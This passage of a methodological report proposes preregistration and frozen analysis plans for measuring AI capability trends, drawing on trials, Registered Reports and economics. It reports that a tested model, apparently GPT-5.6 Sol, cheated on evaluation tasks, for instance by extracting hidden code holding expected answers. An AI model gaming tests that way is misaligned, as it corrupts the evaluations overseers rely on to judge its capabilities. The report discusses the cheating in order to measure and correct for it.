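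Eighteen of the 25 later trials were first funded before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so many of them must have registered after work had begun. Late registration could still have constrained investigators in placebo-controlled trials, because blinding should have kept them from knowing which outcomes favored the treatment. Registration probably contributed to the fall in positive results from 57% to 8%, but the fall is too large to attribute to registration alone.

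### Registered Reports in psychology

Researchers who register a study commit to a plan, but a journal can still reject the study because its result is dull. A Registered Report is a format in which the journal also commits in advance. Researchers send the journal their introduction, methods and analysis plan before they collect data, and reviewers assess whether the question matters and whether the method can answer it. If the reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the result, provided that the researchers follow the plan. Reviewers later check the finished paper against what the journal accepted.

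According to the philosophy paper *Will preregistration solve the replication crisis?*, Chambers proposed the format in 2013, but parapsychologists had tried something similar much earlier. *Registered Reports*, which introduces an early collection of replication studies in social psychology, reports that the editors also invited at least one author of each original study to review the proposed replication. The people most likely to criticize a failed replication could therefore object to its method before anyone knew the result.

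Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 published Registered Reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the article's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports.

The 96% is hard to explain without selective reporting. Researchers conventionally aim for a sample large enough to give an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, and many psychology studies fall short of that. Even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers had been true, honest reports of all the tests should have included many more failures.

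The 44% is harder to interpret. Registered Reports may test hypotheses that are less likely to be true, because the format attracts replications and a promise of publication matters most to researchers who expect a null result. The format also limits authors' freedom in analysis, removes the journal's preference for positive results, and lets reviewers improve the design. The comparison cannot separate the effects of these changes.

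Studies of ordinary preregistration, without a journal's promise to publish, help separate these effects. In *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, presented at a research congress in 2025, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 others on related topics. The share of positive results was almost identical, at 69% and 68%, and effect sizes did not differ significantly. The preregistered studies had larger samples, averaging about 960 participants compared with 537. In a wider set of 300 preregistered studies, the published papers often differed from their plans.

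This result is weaker evidence against preregistration than it first appears. The 99% confidence interval for the share of positive results among preregistered studies runs from about 55% to 79%, so the comparison could have missed a moderate benefit. Researchers who chose to preregister may also have differed from the others in ways that matching by topic would not correct for.

The shares of 44% and 69% are not directly comparable either, because Scheel and colleagues counted one hypothesis per paper and van den Akker and colleagues counted many. Still, the large difference appeared when a journal had accepted the study in advance, and there was no clear difference when researchers had only filed a plan. The journal's commitment may well account for much of the benefit.

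### Registration with and without a plan in economics

Economists started later but adopted the practice quickly. *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics* (2025) found that the number of papers with a preregistration in 19 leading journals rose from 7 in 2017 to 190 in 2023.

The American Economic Association (AEA) opened a registry for randomized trials in 2013. Its form requires only basic information, but about half of researchers also attach a detailed analysis plan, which economists call a pre-analysis plan. The registry therefore makes it possible to compare announcing a study with committing to an analysis, which is directly relevant to AI trends.

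Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Do Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* P-hacking means adjusting an analysis, or choosing among several, to reach statistical significance. They collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomized trials, published in 15 leading economics journals from 2018 to 2021.

Brodeur and colleagues mainly looked for an excess of results just above the usual threshold for significance. A z-statistic is an estimated effect divided by its standard error, and a result is significant at the 5% level when z exceeds 1.96. Without selective analysis or publication, a z of 2.0 should not be much more common than a z of 1.9. If published results cluster just above 1.96, researchers have probably been adjusting their analyses to get there, or journals have been rejecting papers that fell short.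 Brodeur and colleagues compared how often results with z between 1.46 and 2.46 exceeded 1.96 in different groups of studies.

Registration alone made almost no difference. The share above the threshold was about 2 percentage points lower in registered studies, well within the range of chance. Among registered studies, however, the share was about 10 points lower when the researchers had filed a detailed plan. A separate statistical model estimated how much more likely a significant result was to be published than an insignificant one, and it gave a similar picture:

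| Studies | Articles | Relative chance of publication for a significant result |
|---|---|---|
| Not registered in advance | 231 | 1.67 times |
| Registered in advance, all | 83 | 1.65 times |
| Registered without a detailed plan | 39 | 2.09 times |
| Registered with a detailed plan | 44 | 1.38 times |

Bare registration did so little partly because many registrations were vague. Some researchers wrote "health outcomes" when they could have named the incidence of cardiac arrest. About a third of the estimates in registered articles concerned outcomes that were missing from the registration. Many researchers also registered late. Brodeur and colleagues counted a study as registered if its authors filed before the trial ended, and only 29 of the 83 had filed before it began.

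The evidence for detailed plans is weaker than the table suggests. Brodeur and colleagues had not planned this analysis and label it exploratory. The difference appeared at the 5% threshold but not at the 10% threshold. On the threshold test, studies with a plan also did no better than studies without preregistration, so part of the gap exists because studies registered without a plan did poorly. Careful researchers may be more likely both to write a plan and to avoid p-hacking, and Brodeur and colleagues warn that the association might not hold if journals made plans compulsory.

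*Beyond Publication Bias* (Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues, 2026), a larger study of the same registry, extracted 5,048 hypotheses from 317 registered studies and searched for the results eight to nine years later. It found results for only 42% of the hypotheses in the average study. About 64% of the available results were null, which suggests that economists were not simply hiding null results. A detailed plan made little difference to reporting. Results were available for 44% of hypotheses in studies with a plan, which implies about 41% in the others.

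The team then ran an experiment on the authors. Sending an encouraging email with a blank report form had almost no effect on the number of results available. Sending a form that the team had already filled in with the results it could find raised the share available by about 6 percentage points. More than half of the newly available results were already in existing documents but had been hard to find. When authors explained why a result was missing, in about half of cases the intervention had failed or never happened, or nobody had collected the data. Other common reasons were unfinished analysis and samples that were too small.

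These figures depend on how the team interpreted some imprecise registrations, although authors agreed with 82% of the hypotheses they checked. There is also no comparison group, because nobody can list the hypotheses abandoned in an unregistered study. Most results still went unreported, but registration allowed the team to count them.

### What should carry over to AI trends

In *Merits and Limits of Preregistration for Visualization Research*, Besançon, Nosek and colleagues (2024) think preregistration in computer science is likely to be valuable for performance benchmarks of systems and algorithms, but are less sure about design work that changes as it proceeds. In METR's series, running a model on a fixed set of tasks is a benchmark, while adding tasks as models improve is closer to design.

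Of preregistration's benefits, the ability to count missing results should carry over most easily to measuring AI capabilities. Readers currently have no list of the measurements METR meant to make. If METR registered a rule for which models it would measure, readers could identify any that it left out. They could do so even if METR had good reasons for every omission, as many of the economists did.

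The evidence from economics also suggests how detailed the plan would have to be. A registration stating that METR will estimate the doubling time of leading models' 50% horizons would leave the start date open, and moving that date from 2019 to 2024 more than halves the doubling time in METR's January data. Such a registration resembles the bare registrations that made no detectable difference in economics.

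Other benefits depend on features of a trial that an AI trend lacks. A trial's investigators commit to an analysis before the data exist, or while blinding hides what the data mean. For models that METR has already tested, only partial blinding is still possible. Staff could repair faulty tasks and judge suspected cheating without seeing model names or release dates, then record their decisions before restoring the labels. Staff who do not know which model produced a run will find it hard to push the trend toward an expected answer, but experienced staff may recognize a model from its style or ability. Blinding also could not help with the choice of start date.

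Trial investigators also answer their question once, whereas METR returns to the same question with each new model. Every update is another chance to change the tasks or methods after seeing results, so a plan for a series needs rules for revising it. Repetition also makes it easier to correct a flawed plan. Investigators who discover a flaw after a trial's results are out usually cannot run the trial again, but METR could report the result under the original plan, explain the flaw, and register a corrected version for the next models. Besançon and colleagues describe preregistration as "a plan, not a prison", meaning that researchers may depart from it if they say so. Over several rounds, readers could also see how often METR kept to its plans.

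The size of the benefits in other fields is a poor guide to what to expect for AI. Most of the studies above measure bias by counting statistically significant results, because researchers usually want to find an effect. METR's growth estimates do not have to reach significance, and a group's expectations could bias them in either direction. The drop from 57% to 8% in heart trials therefore cannot be used to predict how much a registered plan would change a doubling time, or whether it would lengthen or shorten it.

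Selective reporting distorts estimates as well as tests. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reported a median correlation of 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in their replications. Some decline was likely in any case, because the team replicated only positive results. Much of this kind of inflation occurs because large estimates are more likely to reach significance and so be published. METR's horizon estimates don't need to reach significance to be published, so there is less reason to expect errors of that size or in one direction. A plan would mainly stop METR from switching between defensible estimates after seeing the data, and the result could still be wrong if the plan specified a poor method.

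Preregistered psychology studies had larger samples, and preregistration might bring a similar benefit to measuring AI capability trends. A group that has to state in advance how precise its estimate will be has a reason to look for weak points early, such as long tasks without measured human times. This benefit is plausible but unproven, because the psychology evidence does not establish that preregistration caused the larger samples.

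The protection of Registered Reports is the least likely to carry over to AI research because it depends on an outside body. A medical journal can refuse an unregistered trial, and a drug regulator can refuse to approve a treatment, but METR publishes on its own website without needing anyone's permission. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, note that AI research venues do not require preregistration. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, held workshops on it in 2020 and 2021, but these were small compared with the main event.

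Even a registration requirement can have limited effect. The AEA's journals have required authors to register field experiments since January 2018, but Brodeur and colleagues found that only 35% of the test statistics from randomized trials in those journals came from studies registered before the trial ended. Some of the papers were probably submitted before the rule began, and authors could also comply by registering late. A group measuring AI capabilities could get closer to a Registered Report by asking a journal or funder to review its plan and commit to publishing the next estimate whatever the result. Otherwise, the group would face consequences for ignoring its plan only if readers compared the plan with the published result.

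## Writing the analysis plan

Readers can hold a measuring group to its plan only if the plan is specific enough to show whether the group followed it. The group first has to define the quantity it wants to measure. It then decides how to score attempts in which something goes wrong, and fixes the test settings, the statistical methods and the result that would count as a change in the rate of progress.

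### Defining the estimand

Analysts of a drug trial can use the same data to answer different questions and all call the answer "the effect of the drug". Suppose some patients testing a new painkiller also take a second painkiller. One analyst might use their pain scores as they are, to estimate how patients fare when doctors prescribe the new drug in ordinary conditions. Another might count those patients as failures, and a third might estimate how much pain they would have had without the second painkiller.

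ICH E9(R1), a 2019 addendum to the drug regulators' guideline on trial statistics, tells sponsors to settle this before they choose a statistical method. The addendum's term for something like the second painkiller is an intercurrent event. It happens after treatment starts, and it changes what the outcome means or prevents anyone from observing it. A sponsor defines the estimand by specifying five things, and each has a counterpart in an AI trend:

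| Part of the estimand | Painkiller trial | AI capability trend |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | The drug and dose, compared with a placebo | The model with its prompt, tools and budget |
| Population | Adults with chronic back pain | A population of tasks and a population of models |
| Variable | Pain score after 12 weeks | Success or failure on each attempt |
| Intercurrent events | Taking a second painkiller | Cheating, refusal, exceeding the budget, withdrawal of the model, earlier exposure to the task |
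| Summary | Difference in average pain | Doubling time of the 50% horizon |

The plan should define a population of tasks and a population of models, because a time horizon averages over tasks and a doubling time describes a series of models. The choice of tasks can greatly change the horizon. Thomas Kwa of METR reports that horizons for mathematics are fairly similar to those for software, but that horizons for operating a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter. The plan should therefore name the kind of work and the range of task lengths, for example "software tasks that take a skilled newcomer between one minute and 100 hours".

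The plan could define the model population as every frontier model released in a stated year, including any the group does not manage to test, so that untested models appear as missing data.

The success criterion includes the pass mark and who applies it. In follow-up work, METR found that AI agents' performance drops substantially under holistic rather than algorithmic scoring. A group that switched scoring methods partway through the year would be estimating a different quantity after the switch.

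The summary number needs a definition that works even if growth is not exponential. Suppose a group tests five models released at three-month intervals. Horizons stay flat for three months, rise eightfold at a steady pace over the next six, and stay flat for the last three. Growth from the first model to the last is three doublings in 12 months, or one every 4 months. A straight line fitted to the logarithms of all five horizons gives a doubling time of 3.3 months. Both summaries are reasonable, so the group has to choose one beforehand.

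### Cheating

Cheating has the largest documented effect of all the events that can disturb a measurement. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with its ReAct scaffold. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

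METR calculated the model's 50% horizon in three ways. The last column below shows how each would affect the trend across five hypothetical models released three months apart. Their horizons double every four months when cheating counts as failure, and only the last model's horizon changes with the method, in the same proportion as METR's figures.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol | 95% interval | Doubling time in the example |
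|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | 4.0 months |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 2.3 months |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given | 1.8 months or less |

How one model's cheating is scored could therefore more than double the apparent rate of progress. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

Each option corresponds to a strategy in ICH E9(R1). Counting cheating as failure is a composite strategy, which makes the event part of the outcome. It is METR's standard method and is simple to justify, because a model that cheated did not do the work. But it may understate capability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly.

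Counting cheating as success corresponds to what regulators call a treatment policy strategy, which uses the outcome regardless of what happened along the way. This makes sense only when the supposed cheat is a shortcut that a real client would accept, so it doesn't make sense when a model reads a hidden answer file.

Discarding the attempts assumes that the model would have done about as well on those tasks as on others of similar length. It also left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. Closing the loophole and running the task again is a better way to find out what the model could have done honestly. Regulators would call this a hypothetical strategy. It takes more work, and the group must rerun the repaired task on every model in the comparison, because the repair may have changed its difficulty.

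For a doubling time, counting detected cheating as failure is probably the best primary rule, with reruns on repaired tasks as a planned second analysis. The group also has to specify how it looks for cheating, since any cheating it misses counts as success. If detection improves during the year, cheating that counted as success for earlier models will count as failure for later ones, and progress will look slower. The group can avoid this by applying the final detection method to every model's stored transcripts. The wording of prompts and task instructions also needs to stay the same, because METR believes it can influence how often models cheat.

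METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art, based partly on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend. This is a sensible way to judge risk when a measurement is unclear, but it would be circular to use it to decide which measurements enter the trend, because models that departed from the expected pace would be more likely to be excluded. METR's general policy is to publish a public model's horizon once it has an estimate it "can stand behind". A plan should replace that judgment with a rule, such as publishing every estimate and marking the ones that fail a stated check.

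### Refusals, budgets, withdrawals and leaks

A model may refuse a task because its safeguards classify the request as dangerous. This is a realistic problem for METR's suite, which includes cybersecurity work. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) lists four ways to handle a refusal: exclude it, fill in a likely result, try again, or record it as a separate category.

A refusal is a failure if the estimand is what customers can get a released model to do. If the estimand is the model's underlying ability, it is best to test a version without safeguards, such as the "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI gave METR alongside the final one. But a group cannot count on every developer to provide one, and a series that mixes both kinds of version would confuse changes in ability with changes in access. Excluding refused tasks creates a similar problem, because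 each model would then face a different test. Unlimited retries would give extra chances only to the models that refuse. The easiest rule to apply consistently is to count refusals as failures and publish the refusal rate. If safeguards become stricter during the year, readers can then see how much of any slowdown may come from refusals.

An attempt that runs out of budget can also be interpreted in more than one way. METR gives each attempt a token limit (tokens are the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) and a time limit, then checks after the runs whether the model had enough tokens. A group that raises the limit only when a score looks surprisingly low will bias its results toward what it expects. To avoid this, a group could count every attempt that reaches the limit as a failure, which estimates what models can do within that limit. Or it could adopt the same rule for all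 models, such as one rerun at twice the limit whenever more than 5% of attempts run out.

The unit of the budget also affects the trend. If the price of tokens halves over the year, a fixed dollar budget buys twice as many tokens at the end as at the beginning, so the trend combines better models with cheaper computing. A fixed token budget removes the effect of the price change, but a token from a large model still costs more than one from a small model.

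A developer may withdraw a model before the group finishes testing it. The group can use the attempts it has, test the successor, or list the model as unmeasured. Partial results are usable if the group ran the tasks in random order. If it ran the short tasks first, it would have little data on the long tasks that determine a strong model's horizon. Testing the successor but using the old model's release date would make progress appear earlier than it happened. A developer can also change a model without changing its name. Vaccaro therefore recommends recording the access date and archiving complete inputs and outputs.

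Earlier exposure to a task is the hardest event to detect. A model trained on a task or its solution may recall the answer. Newer models have had more opportunity to see published tasks and solutions, so exposure tends to make progress look faster. The group could leave the scores alone, drop the task for the exposed model, or drop it for every model. Dropping it for every model keeps the comparison fair, and the group can do so as soon as it learns of a leak, without proving which models saw the task.

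ICH E9(R1) distinguishes all of these events from missing data. METR often has to restart runs because its testing infrastructure breaks, which has nothing to do with what the model did. The plan only needs to require a rerun in every such case, whatever the partial result.

### Prompts, tools and attempts

The *Best Practice* document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, recommends scoring every model's output in the same way. It allows prompts and settings to differ when the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best. Measuring a trend in models alone requires one fixed scaffold, while measuring a trend in the best available AI systems requires the best scaffold for each model, chosen by a fixed procedure.

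These are different estimands, and the gap between them may be large. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement software engineers noticed in 2025 came from the tools around the models, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and criticizes METR for not testing them. METR now lists both among the scaffolds it may choose. A group that adopted such tools halfway through the year would see a jump that a fixed scaffold would not show.

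Small changes in wording can also matter. Vaccaro tested AI models for anchoring, a bias in which estimates drift toward an irrelevant number seen just beforehand. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other settings, the effect ranged from reversed to stronger than is typical in people. Success on a software task may well depend less on wording than anchoring does, but the results still support Vaccaro's advice to register prompts word for word.

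Staff need some tasks for adjusting the prompt and tools. As a starting point, the Network suggests using 2 to 5 items for exploration, then 70–80% of the rest for tuning and 20–30% for the final test, although it adds that absolute numbers matter more than percentages. Those shares would work badly for METR. On the January suite of 228 tasks, they would leave roughly 45 to 70 for the final test, including only six to nine of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. METR instead tunes on a small development set and tests on a larger one, which makes sense with so few long tasks. The plan should list the development tasks and cap the staff time spent tuning each model.

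The number of attempts per task should also be fixed, so that nobody adds runs after seeing a disappointing score. METR's six are probably enough. If results on the same task have a correlation of ρ, then k attempts carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.7, chosen here for illustration, six attempts are worth 1.33 independent ones and twelve are worth 1.38. The money would do more good if the group spent it on additional tasks.

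### From attempts to a doubling time

The calculation starts with the human times, and the plan needs to specify how to average them, how to treat failed human attempts and how to use expert estimates. Kwa notes that using the arithmetic mean of successful attempts instead of the geometric mean would raise the averages by about 25%, and that the most important thing was to be consistent. The plan should also specify whether the confidence interval includes uncertainty in the human times. ErnestScribbler found that including it widens the intervals for horizons by 14%.

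Task weights determine how much a large family of similar tasks counts. METR weights each task by 1/√n, where n is the number of tasks in its family, so a family of 16 has a total weight of 4. It would have a weight of 16 if every task counted equally and 1 if every family did. Any of these weightings is defensible as long as researchers don't change it after seeing which families a new model solves.

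The single-slope logistic predicted best in Barry's tests and is a reasonable primary choice for the success curve, since more flexible curves barely change the strongest models' horizons. The group should keep the slope at the value it estimated from earlier models so that each new model doesn't slightly change all the old horizons. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading horizons alongside diagnostic plots. The plan could require these plots as a supplement and include Nguyen and Fithian's spline as a second analysis.

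The curve still produces a horizon estimate when a model is too strong for the suite, as it did with 270 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. Leaving such models out would make progress look slower, while using their estimated horizons could make it look much faster. The group can instead set an upper limit in advance and treat any horizon beyond it as "at least" the limit. Statisticians call these censored observations, and standard methods can fit a trend line to data that include them.

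The definition of a frontier model should not depend on small differences in score. If only record-setting models qualify, a few lucky runs can decide whether a model enters the trend. Kwa thinks it makes little sense to care whether a model is just below the frontier or 10% or 20% above the previous best. Staff can avoid the problem by using a definition they can apply before testing, such as each major developer's most capable public model at release. The full eligible-model rule can then cover cases this definition doesn't settle.

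An analysis plan for a question about the next 12 months should start the trend on the first day of those 12 months. Including models released since 2019 or 2023 would make the trend line more stable, but mostly because it would be describing progress from before the 12 months began.

Finally, the group needs one primary number. Kwa thinks the most important results of METR's original paper are the long-run slope and the date when horizons would reach one month. For a one-year plan, the doubling time is the better choice because errors that lengthen every horizon by the same factor don't change it. The group can still publish 80% horizons and forecast dates as secondary results.

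### What would count as a speed-up

According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic's safety policy already includes a criterion for faster progress. The threshold is twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much to AI research, and the acceleration must plausibly be due to AI automating that research. Unlike most discussions of acceleration, the criterion specifies both a size and a comparison period. But it applies to progress that Anthropic either observes or expects, and "sustained" could mean several different periods.

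The plan also needs a rule for handling uncertainty. METR estimated a twofold speed-up at Anthropic relative to March 2024 to October 2025, and *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 for that estimate. Cotra read METR's report and concluded that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. The central estimate supports that reading, but someone using the same data and threshold could disagree if they required the whole interval to lie above 2.

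A group can calculate beforehand how large a change it could detect. METR's error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, which means a standard error of about 0.51 doublings for each model. For models released at times x₁, x₂ and so on, with an average of x̄, the standard error of the fitted growth rate is

0.51 / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²)

With five models released three months apart, the standard error of the growth rate is 0.054 doublings a month. If the best estimate is one doubling every 4 months, or 0.25 a month, the 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 2.8 to 6.9 months. If the earlier rate was known to be 0.25 doublings a month, growth would have to be about 60% faster for the analysis to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Ten models spread evenly over the year would narrow the interval only to between 3.0 and 6.0 months.

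These figures are approximate because errors shared by all the models would matter less than the formula assumes, real differences between developers would add scatter, and the earlier rate is uncertain. Even so, the figures show that one year of data can reveal only large changes. The plan should therefore allow "no change detected" as a result and note that this is weak evidence of a steady pace.

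### Existing templates

A group could follow an existing protocol, *PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues. It divides an evaluation into six phases and places preregistration at the end of the third, after the goals, design and project plan. The group submits its plan to a time-stamped repository and later adds a final report that explains any departures. Carro and colleagues intend the protocol for any kind of AI evaluation and think it will be particularly valuable to small and medium-sized teams.

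Under PREP-Eval, evaluators explore the collected data and adjust the analysis plan before carrying out the planned analysis. Documenting the adjustments lets readers see them, but the evaluators would still be making them after seeing the results. A group estimating a trend could instead explore results from older models first, and explore the new results only after running the registered analysis.

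Vaccaro's template is more detailed. Researchers register exact model versions, full prompts, sampling settings, token limits, retry rules, primary outcomes and how they will treat refusals. They also disclose what they tried beforehand, including how many prompts and which models, and confirm that data collection has not begun. Vaccaro argues that cheap experiments make an undisclosed search for a preferred result easier, in reply to some economists who have called preregistration pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. A full METR evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, so for METR this argument applies best to the statistical analysis, which staff can repeat quickly and at almost no cost.

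The template is for behavioral experiments on existing models, but a group measuring capability trends cannot register the exact versions of future models. The group could use the staged option, in which researchers register decision rules for later steps. The group would also have to add its own fields for cheating and human completion times, which have no separate entries in Vaccaro's list of researcher choices.

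*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, and two of its authors are METR staff members. One item on its checklist is whether a report gives conditions that would falsify its conclusions, and whether those conditions were preregistered. As worded, developers could satisfy the second part by disclosing that they had not preregistered them. The item is still valuable for measuring trends because it covers interpretation, which is easy to neglect in a plan full of technical settings.

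The Network's document mentions preregistration only in its glossary, which calls it best practice for AI evaluations. The definition includes reviewing and approving the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before work on the new model begins. Drafting a report with blanks for the numbers is a good way to find decisions that have not yet been made. The definition does not mention a public or time-stamped record. The document does not cover evaluations of AI agents and refers readers to other guidance for those, including NIST AI 800-2 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. It also draws on NIST AI 800-2 for three principles of test design: comparability, relevance to real use and control of costs.

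| Template | Most useful part for a trend | What a trend group would have to add or change |
|---|---|---|
| PREP-Eval | Time-stamped plan and final report on departures | Keep new results out of the exploratory step |
| Vaccaro's template | Exact settings and history of earlier trials | Rules for future models, cheating and human times |
| STREAM | Conditions that would falsify the conclusion | A plan, since STREAM governs only the report |
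| The Network's guidance | Draft report before testing; separate tuning data | A public record and rules for agents |

### A sample plan and a vague one

A plan for estimating the doubling time over the next 12 months could read as follows. The suite, scaffold and numerical limits are invented.

> The group will estimate the doubling time of 50% time horizons for frontier models released in 2027, on the software tasks in suite 2.0. The attached rule determines which models are eligible. Each model will make six attempts per task with scaffold 3.1, its registered prompt and 20 million tokens per attempt. Staff will tune only on the 20 listed development tasks. Refusals, cheating and attempts that exceed the budget count as failures. Two reviewers who do not know the model's name will judge suspected cheating, and a third will settle disagreements. The group will drop leaked tasks for all models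 and list withdrawn models as unmeasured. The group will estimate horizons from a logistic curve with the registered slope and weights of 1/√n. Horizons above 100 hours count as "at least 100 hours". The primary result is the doubling time from a straight line fitted to log horizon against release date. With fewer than five models, the group will report no doubling time. The group will rescore the 2025–2026 frontier models by the same rules. It will report a speed-up if the 95% interval for the ratio of new to old growth rates lies above 1, a slowdown if it lies below 1, and "no change detected" otherwise. All other analyses are exploratory. Publication is due by March 31, 2028.

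A vague plan for the same study might be: "The group will track how fast frontier models' time horizons grow over the next 12 months, using its standard suite and methods. It will handle invalid runs appropriately and report whether progress has accelerated." This sounds like a commitment, but it leaves most of the important choices open:

| Wording | Choices left open |
|---|---|
| "Frontier models" | Record-setters or each developer's best model; whether to leave out models the group had no time to test |
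| "Time horizons" | 50% or 80%; type of curve; treatment of models too strong for the suite |
| "Over the next 12 months" | Release dates or test dates; new models alone or a line that begins years earlier |
| "Standard suite and methods" | Task changes during the year; scaffold; tuning; budget; number of attempts |
| "Invalid runs appropriately" | Failure, success, exclusion or rerun for each disturbing event |
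| "Accelerated" | Comparison period; size of the change; degree of certainty |

In the earlier example with five models, a group following the vague plan could count cheating as failure and report a doubling time of four months, or discard the cheating attempts and report 2.3 months. Under the sample plan, only the four-month figure could be the primary result.

The sample still omits details that frozen code would have to specify, such as how to fit a line to horizons recorded as "at least 100" and which resampling procedure produces the interval for the ratio.

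## Freezing the analysis code and reporting departures from the plan

Two careful programmers could follow the sample plan exactly and still publish different confidence intervals. METR computes its intervals by resampling task families with replacement, so a family of 16 tasks can appear twice in one resample. One programmer might treat the two copies as a single family of 32, with a total weight of 5.7 under the 1/√n rule, while the other might treat them as two families of 16, with a total weight of 8. The sample plan allows both, but a finished program does only one, and anyone can read the code to see which.

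A group that freezes its code still needs the written plan, because the plan records what the code is meant to do. Without it, nobody could tell an error in the code from a deliberate choice.

### What to freeze

The same program can give a different answer later if software it depends on has changed. For example, the Python library scikit-learn has changed its default algorithm for fitting logistic regression between versions. A group can avoid this problem by using a container, a file that packages a program with the exact versions of the software it needs.

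Resampling also depends on random numbers, which a program generates from a starting value called a seed. In the earlier example with five models, the ratio of new to old growth has a standard error of about 0.22 if the old rate is known. With 1,000 resamples, changing the seed would typically move the lower end of the 95% interval by about 0.02. A group whose interval began at 0.99 could rerun the program with a few different seeds until the interval began above 1, then report a speed-up. Fixing the seed before the data exist prevents this. Using 100,000 resamples reduces the variation to about 0.002.

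The agent's tools need fixed versions too. Developers keep updating commercial scaffolds such as Claude Code and Codex, so a group using one should store the exact release and turn off automatic updates. The group usually cannot store the model being tested, because the model runs on the developer's servers, so it has to rely on the access dates and transcripts that Vaccaro recommends keeping.

The scorer includes any checks for cheating as well as the program that marks each task. METR, for example, flags possible cheating with keyword searches and language models. The keyword list, the models and their prompts all affect which attempts count as successes, so the group should freeze them too.

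An AI model used as a judge is especially hard to freeze. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) used one to classify the claims in thousands of papers that evaluate language models. They fixed the prompt and set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero, but two runs on their development set gave the same classification only 88.7% of the time. A measuring group should therefore save every verdict and have the frozen analysis read them. Others can then reproduce the published number, even if the verdicts from a fresh run would differ slightly.

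### From simulated data to published output

The group should first test the program on simulated data, so that it can compare the program's output with a known answer. It can invent models whose horizons double every four months, generate their passes and failures on tasks of realistic lengths, and check that the program recovers a doubling time of about four months. It should repeat this many times, because a small bias is easy to miss in one noisy dataset. The simulations should include awkward cases, such as a model that solves every task or a year with only four eligible models. In clinical trials, according to *Addressing researcher fraud*, a second programmer also validates the analysis programs before anyone reveals the treatment groups.

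Next, the group packs its code, settings and container into one archive and publishes a hash of the archive in a registry that records the date. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any length into a short string, usually written as 64 characters. Changing a single letter in the file produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same string. Once the group releases the archive, anyone can recompute the hash and check that it matches the registered one.

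If the code is public from the start, a dated copy in a registry serves the same purpose as a hash. A hash is most useful for parts the group wants to keep private until the analysis is over, such as the keywords it uses to detect cheating.

A hash proves only that the file existed when the group published the hash and has not changed since. Gringras and Salahshoor list hashes for two prompts that they added after registering their study, so those hashes cannot show what they had planned at registration. A dishonest group could also deposit hashes of ten different programs and later reveal only the one that gives the most convenient answer, so readers should check how many registrations the group filed.

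When testing is complete, the group locks the table of results, publishes its hash, and runs the program once. Outsiders cannot verify that it ran only once, but this matters little if the code, seed and data are fixed, because every run gives the same answer. A greater danger is that staff run the program on partial results, dislike the answer, and rescore some attempts before locking the table. Having an outside party run the program would reduce this risk. If the program crashes, staff should fix only what stops it from running and record the change.

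Finally, the group publishes the complete output, including the secondary results and any that look strange.

### Blind analysis

Some decisions, such as whether a task is faulty, have to wait until the group has data. Blind analysis lets analysts make these decisions without seeing how they affect the result. Someone alters the data to hide the true result, and the analysts make their choices and debug their programs on the altered version. They then run the finished analysis on the real data.

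In *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, Klein and Roodman describe the method as widely used in their field and see at least circumstantial evidence that experimenters' expectations had biased earlier measurements. The psychologist MacCoun and the physicist Perlmutter (2015) called for its wider use in other sciences.

Researchers can hide the answer in several ways. *Open research practices* mentions adding noise and shuffling the experimental conditions. *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* recommends shuffling the data points, which removes the relationships between variables but preserves each variable's distribution and amount of missing data. Researchers can then check that an analysis suits the data before they register it.

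*Brain and psychological determinants of placebo pill response in chronic pain patients* gives an example of scrambled labels. A lab member who took no part in the analysis renamed the data files and prepared three versions of the patient groups, only one of which was correct. The analysts ran every analysis on all three.

METR could use blind analysis for new models. A data manager would replace each model's name with a letter and remove its release date. *Flexible Yet Fair* points out that blinding needs at least two parties, one to blind the data and one to design the analysis.

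Reviewers deciding which tasks to remove would see each task's instructions, scoring program and some transcripts, but no success rates. They should review every task or a random sample. If they looked only at tasks that the new models had failed, they would mainly find faults that lower scores, and fixing those would make progress look faster.

When choosing a success curve, analysts would see the task lengths and each lettered model's passes and failures, but no names or dates. They could compare how well different curves predict results on task families left out of the fit, as Barry did.

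Choosing the trend line is harder to blind, because the dates are part of the data. The data manager could pick a secret number k and change each model's horizon:

log₂(displayed horizon) = log₂(true horizon) + k × (months since the first release)

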